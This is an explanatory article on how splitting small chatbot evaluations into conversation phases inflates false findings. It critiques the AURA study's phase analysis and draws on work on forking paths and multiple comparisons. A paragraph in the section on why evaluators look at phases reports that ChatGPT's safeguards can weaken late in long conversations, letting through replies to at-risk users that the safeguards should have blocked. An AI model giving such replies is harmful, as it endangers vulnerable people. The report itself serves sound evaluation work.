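# Splitting small AI evaluations into early, middle and late phases: false findings and how to avoid them

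## What is a phase-by-phase analysis of an AI evaluation?

An AI evaluation tests how well an artificial intelligence system does some job. Chatbots are often tested on whole conversations, and the evaluator can compare two chatbots over each full conversation or part by part. In a phase-by-phase analysis, the evaluator divides every conversation into consecutive phases, usually early, middle and late, and compares the systems separately within each phase. A phase is a block of exchanges, each made up of one user message and the system's reply.

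In a typical small evaluation, a company might want to know whether a revised version, B, of its job-interview coaching chatbot is better than the current version, A. It runs 20 conversations of 15 exchanges with each version, and each group of 20 is called an arm. The users may be real people, but often a second language model plays the user because that is cheaper and easier to repeat. A judge, either a person or another language model, scores every exchange from 0 to 100, producing 600 scores from 40 conversations.

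Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, covers evaluations of this kind, with fewer than 100 test items, and finds almost no guidance on which statistical methods suit them. Common practice is little help either, since only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics, according to a count Arawjo cites. The software that accompanies the paper does not compute statistics for fewer than 15 items, so an arm of 20 conversations is just above the minimum.

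### One data set, several comparisons

The table below shows invented results for the two coaching chatbots. The early phase is exchanges 1 to 5, the middle phase is 6 to 10, and the late phase is 11 to 15.

| | Version A | Version B | Difference (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average score** | | | |
| Whole conversation | 60 | 64 | +4 |
| Early phase | 62 | 63 | +1 |
| Middle phase | 60 | 64 | +4 |
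| Late phase | 58 | 65 | +7 |
| **Change from first to last exchange** | | | |
| Early phase | +2 | +4 | +2 |
| Middle phase | −2 | +4 | +6 |
| Late phase | +2 | −10 | −12 |

An evaluator who planned one overall comparison would report the first row, where B scored four points higher. Splitting the same 600 scores by phase gives the evaluator three differences to report. The evaluator could also claim a trend, because B's lead grows from one point to seven.

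The lower half of the table uses a different measure from the upper half, and the two are easy to confuse. The average level of a phase is the mean of its five exchange scores. The change within a phase is the score at its last exchange minus the score at its first. In the late phase, the two measures give opposite results. Suppose B's average scores over exchanges 11 to 15 are 70, 67, 65, 63 and 60, while A's are 57, 58, 58, 58 and 59. B is ahead at every exchange, and its average level is seven points higher. But B falls by 10 points while A rises by 2, so B does worse by 12 points on the change measure. It is therefore accurate to say both that B was best in the late phase and that B deteriorated during it.

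Noise also affects the measures differently. If one unusual reply shifts the score at exchange 15, the phase average moves by a fifth of that shift and the change moves by all of it, because the change uses only the first and last of the phase's five scores. A user who is talkative throughout, and so draws higher scores, raises the conversation's average level but doesn't affect the change. The change also leaves out any movement between phases. If B ends the middle phase at 66 and starts the late phase at 70, neither phase's change includes that four-point rise.

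### Why evaluators look at phases

Chatbots behave differently at different points in a conversation, and an overall average can hide this. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in 14-exchange chats about the school day. After every second exchange, four AI judges that had not seen the role instructions rated how strongly the symptoms showed, from 0 to 54. In the 200 conversations where the models got no reminder of their role, the average rating fell from 27.5 at the first check to 7.6 at the last, by which point the models had largely stopped playing the part. This gradual departure from the initial instructions is called drift, and a fall that large over 200 conversations is not due to sampling chance.

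An average score can hide a change between early and late answers. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) put real patients' questions and follow-ups to several models and scored the answers against physicians' answers. GPT-5 averaged 65.0 out of 100, with a margin of about two points either way. Its first answers averaged 75.2 and its third answers 59.0, both well outside that margin. Munnangi and Savage attribute most of the drop to harder follow-up questions, so a lower late score may not mean that the model got worse.

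The user can also change during a conversation. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot interviewed members of the German public about migration. An exploratory analysis of the typed interviews found that people's answers grew steadily shorter after about the tenth turn, which the researchers interpreted as fatigue. A tired user gives the system less information, so an evaluator who wants to know how long an interview can usefully run has to look at when the answers start getting shorter.

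For safety, the concern is a system that fails only late in a conversation. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. It gave the example that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer its safeguards should have prevented. One such reply among dozens of good ones barely changes the average score. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described further updates to address risk that emerges over time.

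Models do not always perform worse later in a conversation. In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) asked three small open models yes-or-no questions after conversations of 1 to 21 turns, in steps of five. Phi-4-mini gave more correct answers relative to wrong ones as conversations got longer, whatever the earlier turns contained. Qwen2.5 got worse with length when the earlier turns were meant to mislead it, but improved when they were empty procedural confirmations. Some multi-turn results also compare formats rather than phases. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports a widely cited average drop of 39% when a task is given piece by piece instead of all at once. The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations.

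So an evaluator has good reason to look at phases, and usually weak grounds for predicting what they will show.

### The statistics, with a number for each

Whether the differences in the invented table are more than chance variation depends on how much conversations vary. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the averages for individual conversations have the same standard deviation, 10 points, within each arm, both for each phase and for the whole conversation.

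The standardised difference, d, is the difference between two means divided by their common standard deviation. For the late phase, d = 7 / 10 = 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation makes results from different scoring scales comparable.

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the company repeated the whole evaluation with fresh conversations. For the difference between two arms of 20, it is 10 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 3.2 points. A four-point lead is therefore not much larger than the variation expected from chance alone.

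A p-value expresses this comparison as a probability. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define it as the probability that the test statistic would be at least as large as the one observed if every assumption behind the test were correct, including that there is no real difference. The late phase has a p-value of 0.033, so if A and B were equally good in that phase, about 3 in 100 evaluations would still show a gap of at least seven points in either direction. People often misread the p-value as the probability that A and B are equally good.

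By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is 0.05 or lower. This 5% threshold is supposed to be fixed before anyone sees the data. It means that when there is no real difference, one test in twenty will come out significant regardless, which is a false positive. (Several tests carry a higher risk of at least one such result, the family-wise error rate.)

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true differences that fit reasonably well with the data. For the late phase it runs from 0.6 to 13.4 points, so the result is compatible with both a lead too small to matter and a very large one. The 95% is the share of such intervals that would contain the true value over many valid uses of the method. According to a systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, readers who see intervals make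 fewer mistakes than readers who see only significance tests, but many still overstate the certainty that the true value lies inside the interval.

The four comparisons of average level then look like this:

| Comparison | Difference (B − A) | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | +4 | −2.4 to 10.4 | 0.21 |
| Early phase | +1 | −5.4 to 7.4 | 0.75 |
| Middle phase | +4 | −2.4 to 10.4 | 0.21 |
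| Late phase | +7 | 0.6 to 13.4 | 0.033 |

Power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size, and evaluators commonly aim for 80%. With 20 conversations per arm and the 5% threshold, a standard two-sided test reaches 80% power only if the true difference is about d = 0.9, or nine points on the coaching scale. That is a big gap between two versions of one product. If B's true advantage over the whole conversation were the four points in the table, an evaluation of this size would miss it about three times in four.

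Because the study has low power, the p-value of 0.21 does not show that B is no better than A. Greenland and colleagues point out that a non-significant result does not show that there is no effect, and that even a large effect can go undetected in a small study. The whole-conversation interval, from −2.4 to 10.4, is compatible with B being slightly worse than A and with B being much better. These 40 conversations therefore cannot support the claim that "the versions did not differ overall".

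### When an analysis is post hoc

An analysis is post hoc when the evaluator chose it, or decided how to interpret it, after seeing the results. In the most obvious case, the company planned one overall comparison, got p = 0.21, and then split the conversations into phases to see whether B did better in any of them. It is also post hoc to move a phase boundary because of the results, for example by testing exchanges 10 to 15 after finding no significant difference in exchanges 11 to 15.

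Greenland and colleagues stress that the calculation of a p-value assumes nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. Someone who searches through phases and reports the one with the smallest p-value breaks that assumption, so the printed 0.033 no longer has its stated meaning. Readers can't detect the search from the p-value alone, because the arithmetic is the same either way.

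A less obvious case arises when the evaluator listed the phases in advance. Suppose the company's plan says only "we will compare early, middle and late phases". The late phase comes out significant, and the company plausibly explains that B remembers what users said earlier, which helps more as the conversation goes on. But the company could also have explained a significant early phase by B's better opening questions, or a significant middle phase by B's ability to cope once the easy topics run out. It could even explain the ten-point fall within B's late phase, since a chatbot with a long memory might start to repeat itself.

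In that situation, the evaluator planned the split into phases but not the explanation. The plan did not say which phase should differ, in which direction, or whether level or change would count. The evaluator based the memory explanation on the late-phase result, so that result cannot also test the explanation. At most, it is evidence that the versions differed in the late phase. Published work can follow this pattern. For example, *AURA* (Tang and Shang, 2025) lists three phases in the design of a chatbot evaluation and explains one version's late decline alongside the results.

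Calling a finding post hoc does not imply that anyone did something wrong. Wuttke and colleagues call their finding about shrinking answers exploratory, and readers can treat it as worth investigating further. A report becomes misleading when it presents such a finding as though someone had predicted it. Readers often cannot tell, because a phase table looks the same whether the explanation came before or after the data.

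## How have published studies split interactions into phases, and what did they conclude?

In their AURA evaluation, published in October 2025, Tang and Shang report results for every phase and then draw a general rule from one of them.

### How AURA chooses its questions

AURA (Adaptive Understanding through Reinforcement Learning for Assessment) is a chatbot that interviews university students and staff about life on campus. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, measures the results and increasingly chooses the actions that worked. AURA's actions are five types of question: asking for a concrete example, asking the user to go deeper, moving to a related topic, acknowledging what the user said, and inviting the user to continue.

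After every answer, AURA computes a response-quality score between 0 and 1. Length counts for 20% of the score, with full marks at 29 words, and first-person pronouns count for 20%, with full marks at three. The strength of emotional language counts for 35%, and mentions of specific things, times and places count for 25%. A long, personal, emotional and specific answer therefore scores well even if the university can't use it.

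AURA begins each conversation with a table of the expected gain in the score from asking each type of question at each level of user engagement. Tang and Shang estimated these gains from 96 real conversations with an earlier chatbot, TigerGPT. Most of the time, AURA asks the type of question with the highest expected gain. The rest of the time it picks a type at random, which researchers call exploration, so that it also tries questions it would otherwise skip.

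AURA then updates the estimate for the question it just asked, moving it 30% of the way towards the change it observed. If the estimate was a gain of 0.10 and the score rose by 0.30, the new estimate is 0.16. AURA discards its updates at the end of the conversation and starts the next user with the original table, so what it learns about a user can only help within that conversation.

### The four arms

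The main design question was how much AURA should explore. The evaluation compared three settings with a baseline that did not learn:

- **Configuration 1 (15%)** chose a random question type 15% of the time.
- **Configuration 2 (30%)** did so 30% of the time.
- **Configuration 3 (decaying)** started at about 40% and fell steadily to 5% by exchange 15.
- **The baseline** always chose at random, in the proportions TigerGPT had used. About 62% of its choices were requests for a concrete example.

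Each arm had 20 conversations of 15 exchanges. No people took part. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, simulated each of four students five times per arm: a biology senior, a psychology junior, a computer science sophomore and an English senior.

The main measure was the change in score over the whole conversation, from exchange 1 to exchange 15. Tang and Shang compared each configuration with the baseline and state that they did not correct the p-values for multiple comparisons.

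| Arm | Change, exchange 1 to 15 (standard deviation) | Difference from baseline | p-value | d | Average score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.006 (0.118) | | | | 0.513 | 0.465 |
| 15% | +0.087 (0.190) | +0.093 | 0.078 | 0.573 | 0.535 | 0.538 |
| 30% | +0.070 (0.106) | +0.076 | 0.044 | 0.660 | 0.553 | 0.582 |
| Decaying | +0.034 (0.135) | +0.040 | 0.345 | 0.302 | 0.525 | 0.517 |

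Only the 30% version beat the baseline significantly, and Tang and Shang conclude that 30% "proved optimal". But the 15% version had the larger average gain. Its gain was not significant because its conversations varied more.

A claim about the best setting needs a test of one configuration against another, and the paper doesn't include one. The published means and standard deviations allow a rough test. The 15% version leads the 30% version by 0.017 on the main measure, with a p-value of about 0.7 if the 20 conversations in each arm are independent. This measure therefore gives no basis for ranking the two.

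The 30% version has a stronger result on a secondary measure, the final score, where it reached 0.582 against the baseline's 0.465 (p = 0.005). But part of that difference existed before AURA had chosen any follow-up questions. Subtracting each arm's change from its final score gives first-answer scores of about 0.51 for the 30% version and 0.47 for the baseline. The main measure, the change in score, removes this initial difference, which is a good reason to prefer it. The paper's discussion section mixes the two measures, pairing the gain of about 0.12 in the final score with the d of 0.66 for the change.

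### The power claim

Tang and Shang state that 20 conversations per arm gave them power above 0.80 to detect a difference of d = 0.65 or more. For the test they used, the power at d = 0.65 is actually about 0.5, and they would have needed about 38 conversations per arm to reach 0.80. With 20 matched pairs, the power would be about 0.79, so they may have used a calculation meant for paired data.

The mistake affects how to read the non-significant results. If a version of AURA truly beat the baseline by d = 0.65, this evaluation had about a 50% chance of missing it. The p-value of 0.078 for the 15% version is therefore poor evidence that 15% is too little exploration, but Tang and Shang take it as a sign that the version sampled too few kinds of question.

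### The phase results

To find out why the 30% version had done best, Tang and Shang split the conversations into three phases of five exchanges each. The table gives the average change from the first exchange to the last within each phase, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Phase | Baseline | 15% | 30% | Decaying | Significant difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (1–5) | +0.058 (0.169) | +0.069 (0.174) | +0.053 (0.101) | +0.066 (0.142) | None |
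| Middle (6–10) | +0.021 (0.128) | +0.004 (0.193) | −0.016 (0.117) | +0.041 (0.157) | None |
| Late (11–15) | +0.010 (0.150) | −0.116 (0.143) | +0.043 (0.131) | −0.016 (0.151) | 15% version, p = 0.025 |

Comparing each of the three versions with the baseline in three phases makes nine tests. The only significant difference was in the late phase, where the 15% version's score fell by 0.116 while the baseline's rose by 0.010. Later sections correct this result for multiple tests, compare the early and late phases directly, and address the steps and conversations missing from the table.

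Tang and Shang also compared average levels in the early and middle phases. The 30% version averaged 0.542 against the baseline's 0.493 in the early phase (p = 0.006), and 0.559 against 0.519 in the middle phase (p = 0.013). These p-values appear to be based on the number of exchanges instead of the number of conversations, and a later section recalculates them. Tang and Shang attribute the early lead to better choices of question, but the 30% version was already ahead by about 0.041 at exchange 1, close to its average lead of 0.049 for the phase.

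### What was planned

Tang and Shang split the conversations into three phases of equal length rather than choosing boundaries that favored a particular result. They list the same phases among their evaluation metrics and include the non-significant results in their published table.

The plan was much less specific about what the phases would show. It included an analysis of "quality trajectories" but didn't specify whether the level of quality or the change in quality would count. The three planned comparisons in the statistics section match the three overall tests, and the phase tests are additional. The paper mentions no preregistration, so readers have no dated record of what the researchers decided before they saw the data.

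The design section partly anticipates the later explanation by suggesting that 30% exploration might stop the chatbot from settling too early on a poor set of questions. But it also gives equally reasonable hypotheses for the other settings. Exploring only 15% of the time might keep the chatbot from straying from what it had learned, and a decaying rate might let it discover good questions first and refine its choices afterwards. One of these hypotheses would have fitted whichever version did best, but none predicts a decline in exchanges 11 to 15.

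### From one late decline to a general rule

Tang and Shang call the 15% version's decline a "late-phase collapse". They say the chatbot explored too little, settled on a poor set of questions and could not adjust as the conversation moved on. They state as a "fundamental design principle" that in short conversations, a steady, moderate rate of exploration works better than a low rate or one that falls over time.

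The evaluation did not test this mechanism. A direct test would check whether the 15% version kept repeating the same types of question in the late phase, but the paper reports question types only for whole conversations. By that measure the versions look fairly similar, with requests to go deeper making up 53% of questions in the 15% version and 48% in the 30% version. Over 15 exchanges, the 30% version would ask about two more random questions per conversation than the 15% version.

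The decaying version fits the explanation poorly. It explored about 14% of the time at exchange 11 and 5% at exchange 15, so it explored less than the 15% version throughout the late phase, yet its score fell by only 0.016. Its heavy early exploration might have protected it by giving it better estimates before it stopped experimenting. Tang and Shang argue instead that early exploration added noise and disrupted learning. The phase table gives little support for their view, because the decaying version gained more than the 30% version in both the early and middle phases, and its early changes varied less than the baseline's.

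Even if the late decline is real, the rule is much broader than the evidence supports. The evaluation covered two fixed rates and one decaying schedule, with one learning rate and one language model playing all the users. The paper lists the simulated users and the small set of earlier conversations used for the estimates as limitations, but not the number of conversations per arm or the number of tests.

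### Explaining differences that were not significant

Tang and Shang also treat several phase results as meaningful when they could easily be noise. The clearest example is their explanation of two falls of 0.016 in the table. They call the 30% version's fall in the middle phase "normal fluctuation", but take the decaying version's fall in the late phase as a sign that too much early exploration had disrupted its learning. Both falls are smaller than their standard errors, so neither can be distinguished from no change.

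Tang and Shang also interpret the 30% version's late phase too generously. Its score rose by 0.043, against 0.010 for the baseline, with a p-value of 0.544. They acknowledge that the difference is not significant, but still describe it as consistent positive adaptation. They also use it to explain why the 30% version did well overall, though the difference is too uncertain to support that explanation.

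The conclusions also depend on the choice of measure. In the middle phase, the 30% version had the highest average level but declined slightly, and Tang and Shang stress the level. In the late phase, the 15% version had the highest average level, 0.562, but declined, and they stress the decline. They openly call this a paradox, but an evaluator who had decided beforehand to judge phases by average level would have ranked the 15% version first in the late phase and would not have had to explain a collapse.

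### The finding in a later dissertation

*New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-Being* (Tang, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, repeats the phase analysis almost word for word, along with the power claim. The conversations and numbers are the same, so it is a second report of the same experiment, not a replication.

The dissertation's summaries state the finding more firmly and give the phase results without p-values. Tang writes that low exploration "degraded late-phase quality" and recommends the 30% setting for deployment. According to the abstract, the results indicate that learning within a conversation "mitigates late-phase drop-off across heterogeneous campus users". In the phase table, however, the baseline's score rose slightly, so it had no late drop-off to mitigate. The only clear drop came from a version of AURA, and the users were four characters played by a language model.

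### Other ways of cutting time

Researchers who study how people work with machines also divide sessions into phases. The two studies below, like AURA, are published examples of the practice, but they can't show how common it is. Measuring that would require a count over a defined set of papers.

In *Towards Deeper Understanding of Natural User Interactions in Virtual Reality*, Ghamandi, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) asked 34 students to assemble objects with the help of a virtual robot arm. An experimenter secretly controlled the arm, so participants could instruct it however they liked. In one task they built a LEGO model alongside the robot, and in the other they told it where to place components on a circuit board. The researchers counted explicit commands, such as to put a red block on an orange one, and implicit ones, such as "pick up this and put it here".

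They split each task at 20% and 80% of completion, which makes the middle phase three times as long as either of the others. Within each phase they tested whether participants used one kind of command more than the other. For the LEGO task, the averages per participant were:

| Part of the LEGO task | Explicit commands | Implicit commands | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 1.21 | 0.56 | 0.021 |
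| 20–80% | 4.18 | 2.26 | 0.022 |
| 80–100% | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

In the circuit-board task, implicit commands were significantly more common in all three phases. Ghamandi and colleagues conclude that participants increased their use of implicit commands over time in the LEGO task but not in the circuit-board task. The averages are consistent with this, with the implicit share in the LEGO task rising from about 32% to 43%. However, the tests only compare the two kinds of command within each phase, not one phase with another. The last phase also contained fewer than two of these commands per participant, so a significant result was unlikely.

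The same researchers also split the same sessions into quarters to analyze pointing gestures. They compared every pair of quarters in each of the two tasks, making 12 tests, and mention no correction for multiple comparisons. The only significant difference was in the LEGO task, where the average point lasted 0.24 seconds in the first quarter and 0.39 seconds in the last (p = 0.013). Comparing quarters with each other does at least test directly for change. For this analysis, however, the researchers dropped the rule they used elsewhere in the study, which counted only points lasting at least half a second.

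Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Moving Phones, Active Peers*, set phase boundaries by events instead of by a fixed share of the session. They observed 14 groups of four strangers planning a student event, with everyone's phone on a small motorised stand. The phones moved to draw quiet members into the discussion in seven groups and stayed still in the other seven.

The researchers divided the main working stage into three parts based on pilot sessions. In the first, members read their own materials. The second began with the first discussion among more than two members and ended when the organisers announced that 15 minutes were left. The third lasted until the end of the task. These boundaries suit the task better than equal blocks of time would, but they depend partly on how the groups behave, so if moving phones get people talking sooner, the first part also becomes shorter.

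Pan and colleagues measured how evenly members shared the speaking time and how evenly they took turns after one another. Both measures run from 0 to 1 and count silence as zero. In the first part, the groups with moving phones scored significantly higher on both, which the researchers attributed to long silences in the other groups. In the second part, only turn-taking differed significantly (p = 0.044), and in the third, only speaking time did (p = 0.026).

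Pan and colleagues do not build a story around that switch from turn-taking to speaking time, and they point out that the groups with moving phones scored higher on every measure throughout. They say they left the p-values unadjusted because the study was exploratory and had few groups, and that they do not treat them as confirmation. With seven groups per arm, a standard test reaches 80% power only for a difference of about d = 1.6 or larger, so a measure could easily be significant in one part and not in the next even if nothing had really changed. The paper's introduction is less cautious and says the analyses "showed" that the moving phones balanced participation and turn-taking.

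## How often does testing each phase separately give a false finding?

Suppose versions A and B of the coaching chatbot are equally good at every point in the conversation, so any significant difference between them is a false positive. A single planned test at the 5% threshold would give a false positive in 5% of evaluations. An evaluator who tests the early, middle and late phases separately has three chances of getting one.

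### The family-wise error rate

Call the threshold α and the number of tests m. When there is no real difference, each test comes out non-significant, as it should, with probability 1 − α. If the tests are independent, so that the result of one carries no information about the others, these probabilities multiply, and all m tests come out non-significant with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. The family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive, is what remains:

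1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

For three phases tested at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. AURA's phase table has nine tests, which raises the chance to 37%.

Luck and Gaspelin (2017), in *How to get statistically significant effects in any ERP experiment*, compared this formula with a simulation of 10,000 brain-recording experiments with no real effects. Each experiment involved 15 tests, for which the formula gives a 53.7% chance of at least one significant result. In the simulation, 53.3% of experiments had at least one, although each test alone was significant in only about 5%.

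The 14.3% applies to evaluations in which the arms do not differ in any phase. The probability that a particular significant phase is a false positive is different because it also depends on how often evaluators compare versions that really differ and how often their tests detect the difference.

### Correlated phases

Phases of the same conversation are rarely independent. If chance gives B more of the talkative users, B's average score will be higher in all three phases, and the three tests will tend to give false positives together. The average number of false positives is still 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 per evaluation, but fewer evaluations contain any, and those that do are more likely to contain two or three.

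Independence is therefore the worst case, as Šidák (1967) proved in *Rectangular Confidence Regions for the Means of Multivariate Normal Distributions*. Let Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ be the differences between the arms in the three phases, each divided by its standard error. A two-sided test at the 5% threshold is significant when Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the three values are jointly normal (each has a bell-shaped distribution, and so does any weighted sum of them) and the arms do not really differ, then

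P(all three lie within ±1.96) ≥ 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95

The left side is the chance of no false positive, so the family-wise error rate can't exceed 14.3%. The proof relies on how correlated differences move together. The closer the early difference is to zero, the closer the later differences centre to zero, and the more likely they are to stay within the limits.

Khatri proved the same inequality independently, and Royen later proved a more general version, according to *A refinement of the Šidák-Khatri inequality and a strong Gaussian correlation conjecture* (Assouline, Chor and Sadovsky, 2024). *Stochastic Domination of Gaussian Maxima* (2026) proves that the two sides are equal only when the correlations are all zero. Any correlation, positive or negative, therefore brings the rate below 14.3%. It can't fall below 5%, because three perfectly correlated phases amount to a single test.

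The table shows how the rate falls, assuming normally distributed differences and the same correlation between every pair of phases.

| Correlation between phases | Chance of at least one false positive | Share of these cases with exactly one significant phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 9.8% | 62% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 0% |

Correlation helps less than one might expect. At 0.5, the rate is still two and a half times the advertised 5%.

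Average levels in different phases tend to be correlated because each user's constant traits affect every phase. Measuring the change within a phase removes the effect of those traits, so the error rate for changes is closer to the 14.3% expected from three independent tests. AURA's phase table uses changes. Its nine tests compare three versions with the same baseline, which makes the tests correlated and lowers the error rate from 37% to about 33%, assuming the phases are independent and the arms are equally variable.

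Šidák's 1967 proof covers cases where the standard deviations are known, or unknown but equal. It doesn't cover tests that estimate a separate standard deviation for each phase, as phase tests usually do. But the chance of at least one false positive can never be greater than the sum of the separate chances. So if each of three planned phase tests really has a 5% error rate, that chance is at most about 14% where the proof applies and 15% where it doesn't.

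### Why the false finding usually sits in one phase

Among 10,000 evaluations with three independent phases and no real differences, about 1,426 would contain a false positive. Of these, 1,354 would have a significant result in one phase, 71 in two, and one in all three. So about 95% of the evaluations with a false positive would have it in only one phase.

When the phases are nearly independent, a false finding usually appears in only one of them. This is also the pattern that evaluators are most likely to explain by timing. If only the late phase is significant, an evaluator may reason that noise would have affected the whole conversation, so something must have happened near the end. But noise is equally likely to make any of the three phases significant, and either version may come out ahead. Chance can therefore produce six different findings, from "A starts better" to "B finishes better",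 each as easy to explain afterwards as B's late lead in the coaching example.

### How many ways are there to cut a conversation?

The calculation so far assumes that the evaluator fixed the three phases in advance. A conversation of 15 exchanges has 14 gaps where a boundary could go, and three phases need two boundaries, so there are (14 × 13) / 2 = 91 possible divisions. Some of these are odd, with a phase only one exchange long. If every phase must have at least three exchanges, 28 divisions remain. One is AURA's 5, 5 and 5. Another is 3, 9 and 3, which comes from the 20% and 80% boundaries that Ghamandi and colleagues used in their virtual reality study.

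Other choices multiply this number. Suppose the company has two scores, such as helpfulness and the quality of the user's answers, and can analyse either the average level of a score or its change. It also has three new versions to compare with the current one, and could keep or exclude conversations in which the chatbot repeated itself. That makes 28 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 672 possible analyses, each with three phase tests.

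The formula for independent tests doesn't apply to these numbers because many of the analyses are nearly the same. The 28 divisions contain only 42 different phases, most of which overlap. If an evaluator moves the start of the late phase from exchange 11 to exchange 10 and tests the average level again, the two tests share five exchanges. When scores vary independently from one exchange to the next, this second test raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 7%.

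Switching between level (a phase's average score) and change (its last score minus its first) raises the rate of false findings more. The two measures are uncorrelated if scores vary equally at every exchange, because a high last score raises both, while a high first score raises the average and lowers the change. Testing both in one phase is therefore close to running two independent tests, with an error rate of nearly 10%. Testing both in all three phases gives a rate of up to 26%.

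### The garden of forking paths

Testing only one phase can produce false findings as often as testing all three, if the evaluator picks the phase after looking at the averages. Suppose the late phase has the largest gap, so the evaluator tests only that one. If the phases are equally variable, the largest gap is significant whenever any of the three gaps would have been. The chance of a false finding is therefore the same as with all three tests, up to 14.3%.

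Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that many false findings arise because researchers choose their analysis after seeing the data. A researcher typically runs one reasonable analysis, but would have run a different and equally reasonable one if the data had come out differently. Gelman and Loken doubt that researchers commonly run test after test and report the best result, as critics often imagine. Because the researcher sees only one data set, each decision seems to follow naturally from the theory and doesn't feel like a choice.

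Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticise researchers for analyses they never ran, because a p-value depends on all the data sets that chance could have produced. Calculating it correctly requires knowing what the researcher would have done with each one. If some would have led to a test of the early phase instead, the ordinary calculation leaves out those opportunities for a false positive.

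One of their examples is very close to a phase analysis. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported evidence that students could sense the future position of erotic pictures. Gelman and Loken point out that better results in the second half of the session could have counted as evidence of learning, and better results in the first half as evidence of fatigue.

Two research teams used different time windows to study how women's behaviour varies over the menstrual cycle, in papers published in the same journal in the same year. One compared days 6 to 14 with all other days, and the other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Both got significant results. Because either choice is defensible, a researcher could pick whichever one suited the data and sincerely describe it as standard practice.

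Gelman and Loken also consider a researcher who admits that different data would have led to a different analysis, and says that a paper should report what was found. They have some sympathy with this answer, but they think the researcher can then no longer claim that chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.

The argument does not prove that any particular finding is false. It also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody can list every analysis a researcher might have run. Gelman and Loken say the problem would matter much less if the real differences and samples were large and the measurements precise. Evaluations with 20 conversations per arm rarely meet these conditions.

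### How much do ordinary choices add?

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used simulations to estimate how often several common practices produce false findings, with 15,000 random data sets for each practice. The basic design had two groups of 20, the same size as AURA's arms, with no real differences between them. The table shows how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5% threshold.

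| What the researcher does | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Tests two measures with a correlation of 0.5, and also their average | 9.5% |
| Tests 20 observations per group, then adds 10 per group and tests again if the first result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Tries the analysis with and without gender, and also tests whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Runs three groups and reports any pair, or the trend across all three | 12.6% |
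| Combines the first two practices | 14.4% |
| Combines the first three | 30.9% |
| Combines all four | 60.7% |

The first row applies directly to conversations. An evaluator who splits each conversation into two equal halves and tests each half and the whole is testing two correlated measures and their average. Simmons and colleagues add that the false-positive rate would be higher if the two measures were less correlated.

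The lower rows of the table matter more for an evaluator deciding how much to worry. None of the four practices raises the false-positive rate above 13% alone, but together they make a false positive more likely than not. Splitting by phase is seldom the only choice an evaluator has in the analysis. There may also be several versions to compare and the option of running a few more conversations.

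Simmons and colleagues also used these practices in a real experiment and got an absurd result. Students who listened to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their birth dates, than students who heard a different song (p = 0.040). The short version of the write-up was truthful but didn't mention a third song, about a dozen other questions, or that the researchers had checked the results after roughly every ten participants. The difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for the age of each student's father, and the p-value without that adjustment was 0.33.

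Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) objects that the 60.7% figure assumes researchers combine all four practices in every study, which it describes as fraud. The objection is fair if someone reads the figure as the share of published findings that are false. The simulations show how these practices affect the error rate, but don't measure how often researchers use them.

### The closest precedent: choosing time windows in brain recordings

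Brain researchers have faced the same problem for years when they split recordings into time windows. They place electrodes on a person's head, record the voltage after each picture or sound, average the recordings into a wave, and choose which stretch of the wave to compare between conditions. *The electrophysiology of language production* reports that testing several time windows is common in the field and warns that this inflates the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false finding across all the tests.

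Luck and Gaspelin showed how easily this can produce a convincing false finding. They used brain recordings from 12 adults who had watched a series of letters and digits, and presented the analysis as a study of whether the brain notices when a character repeats. They saw two gaps between repeated and non-repeated characters in the averaged waves, and tested one from 50 to 150 milliseconds after the character appeared and the other from 150 to 250 milliseconds. The early difference was significant on the right side of the head (p = 0.031), and so was the later one (p = 0.026). The natural conclusion was that the brain detects repetition within about 100 milliseconds and that this affects later processing.

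In fact, Luck and Gaspelin had randomly labelled 128 of each person's trials "repetitions" and 512 "non-repetitions", so both differences were noise and the account of their timing had no basis.

Luck and Gaspelin call the cause "multiple implicit comparisons". A researcher who looks along the waves for gaps informally compares hundreds of points, then runs formal tests only where a gap has appeared. When Luck and Gaspelin formally tested every time point at every electrode, many results were significant, but none survived a correction for the number of tests.

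An evaluator who plots two chatbots' scores by exchange and then draws a phase around the widest gap is doing the same thing on a smaller scale. The inflation should be smaller, because there are far fewer places for a chance gap to appear in fifteen exchanges than in hundreds of voltage readings at many electrodes. With equal phases like AURA's, the precedent applies mainly to how an evaluator chooses which phase and measure to report.

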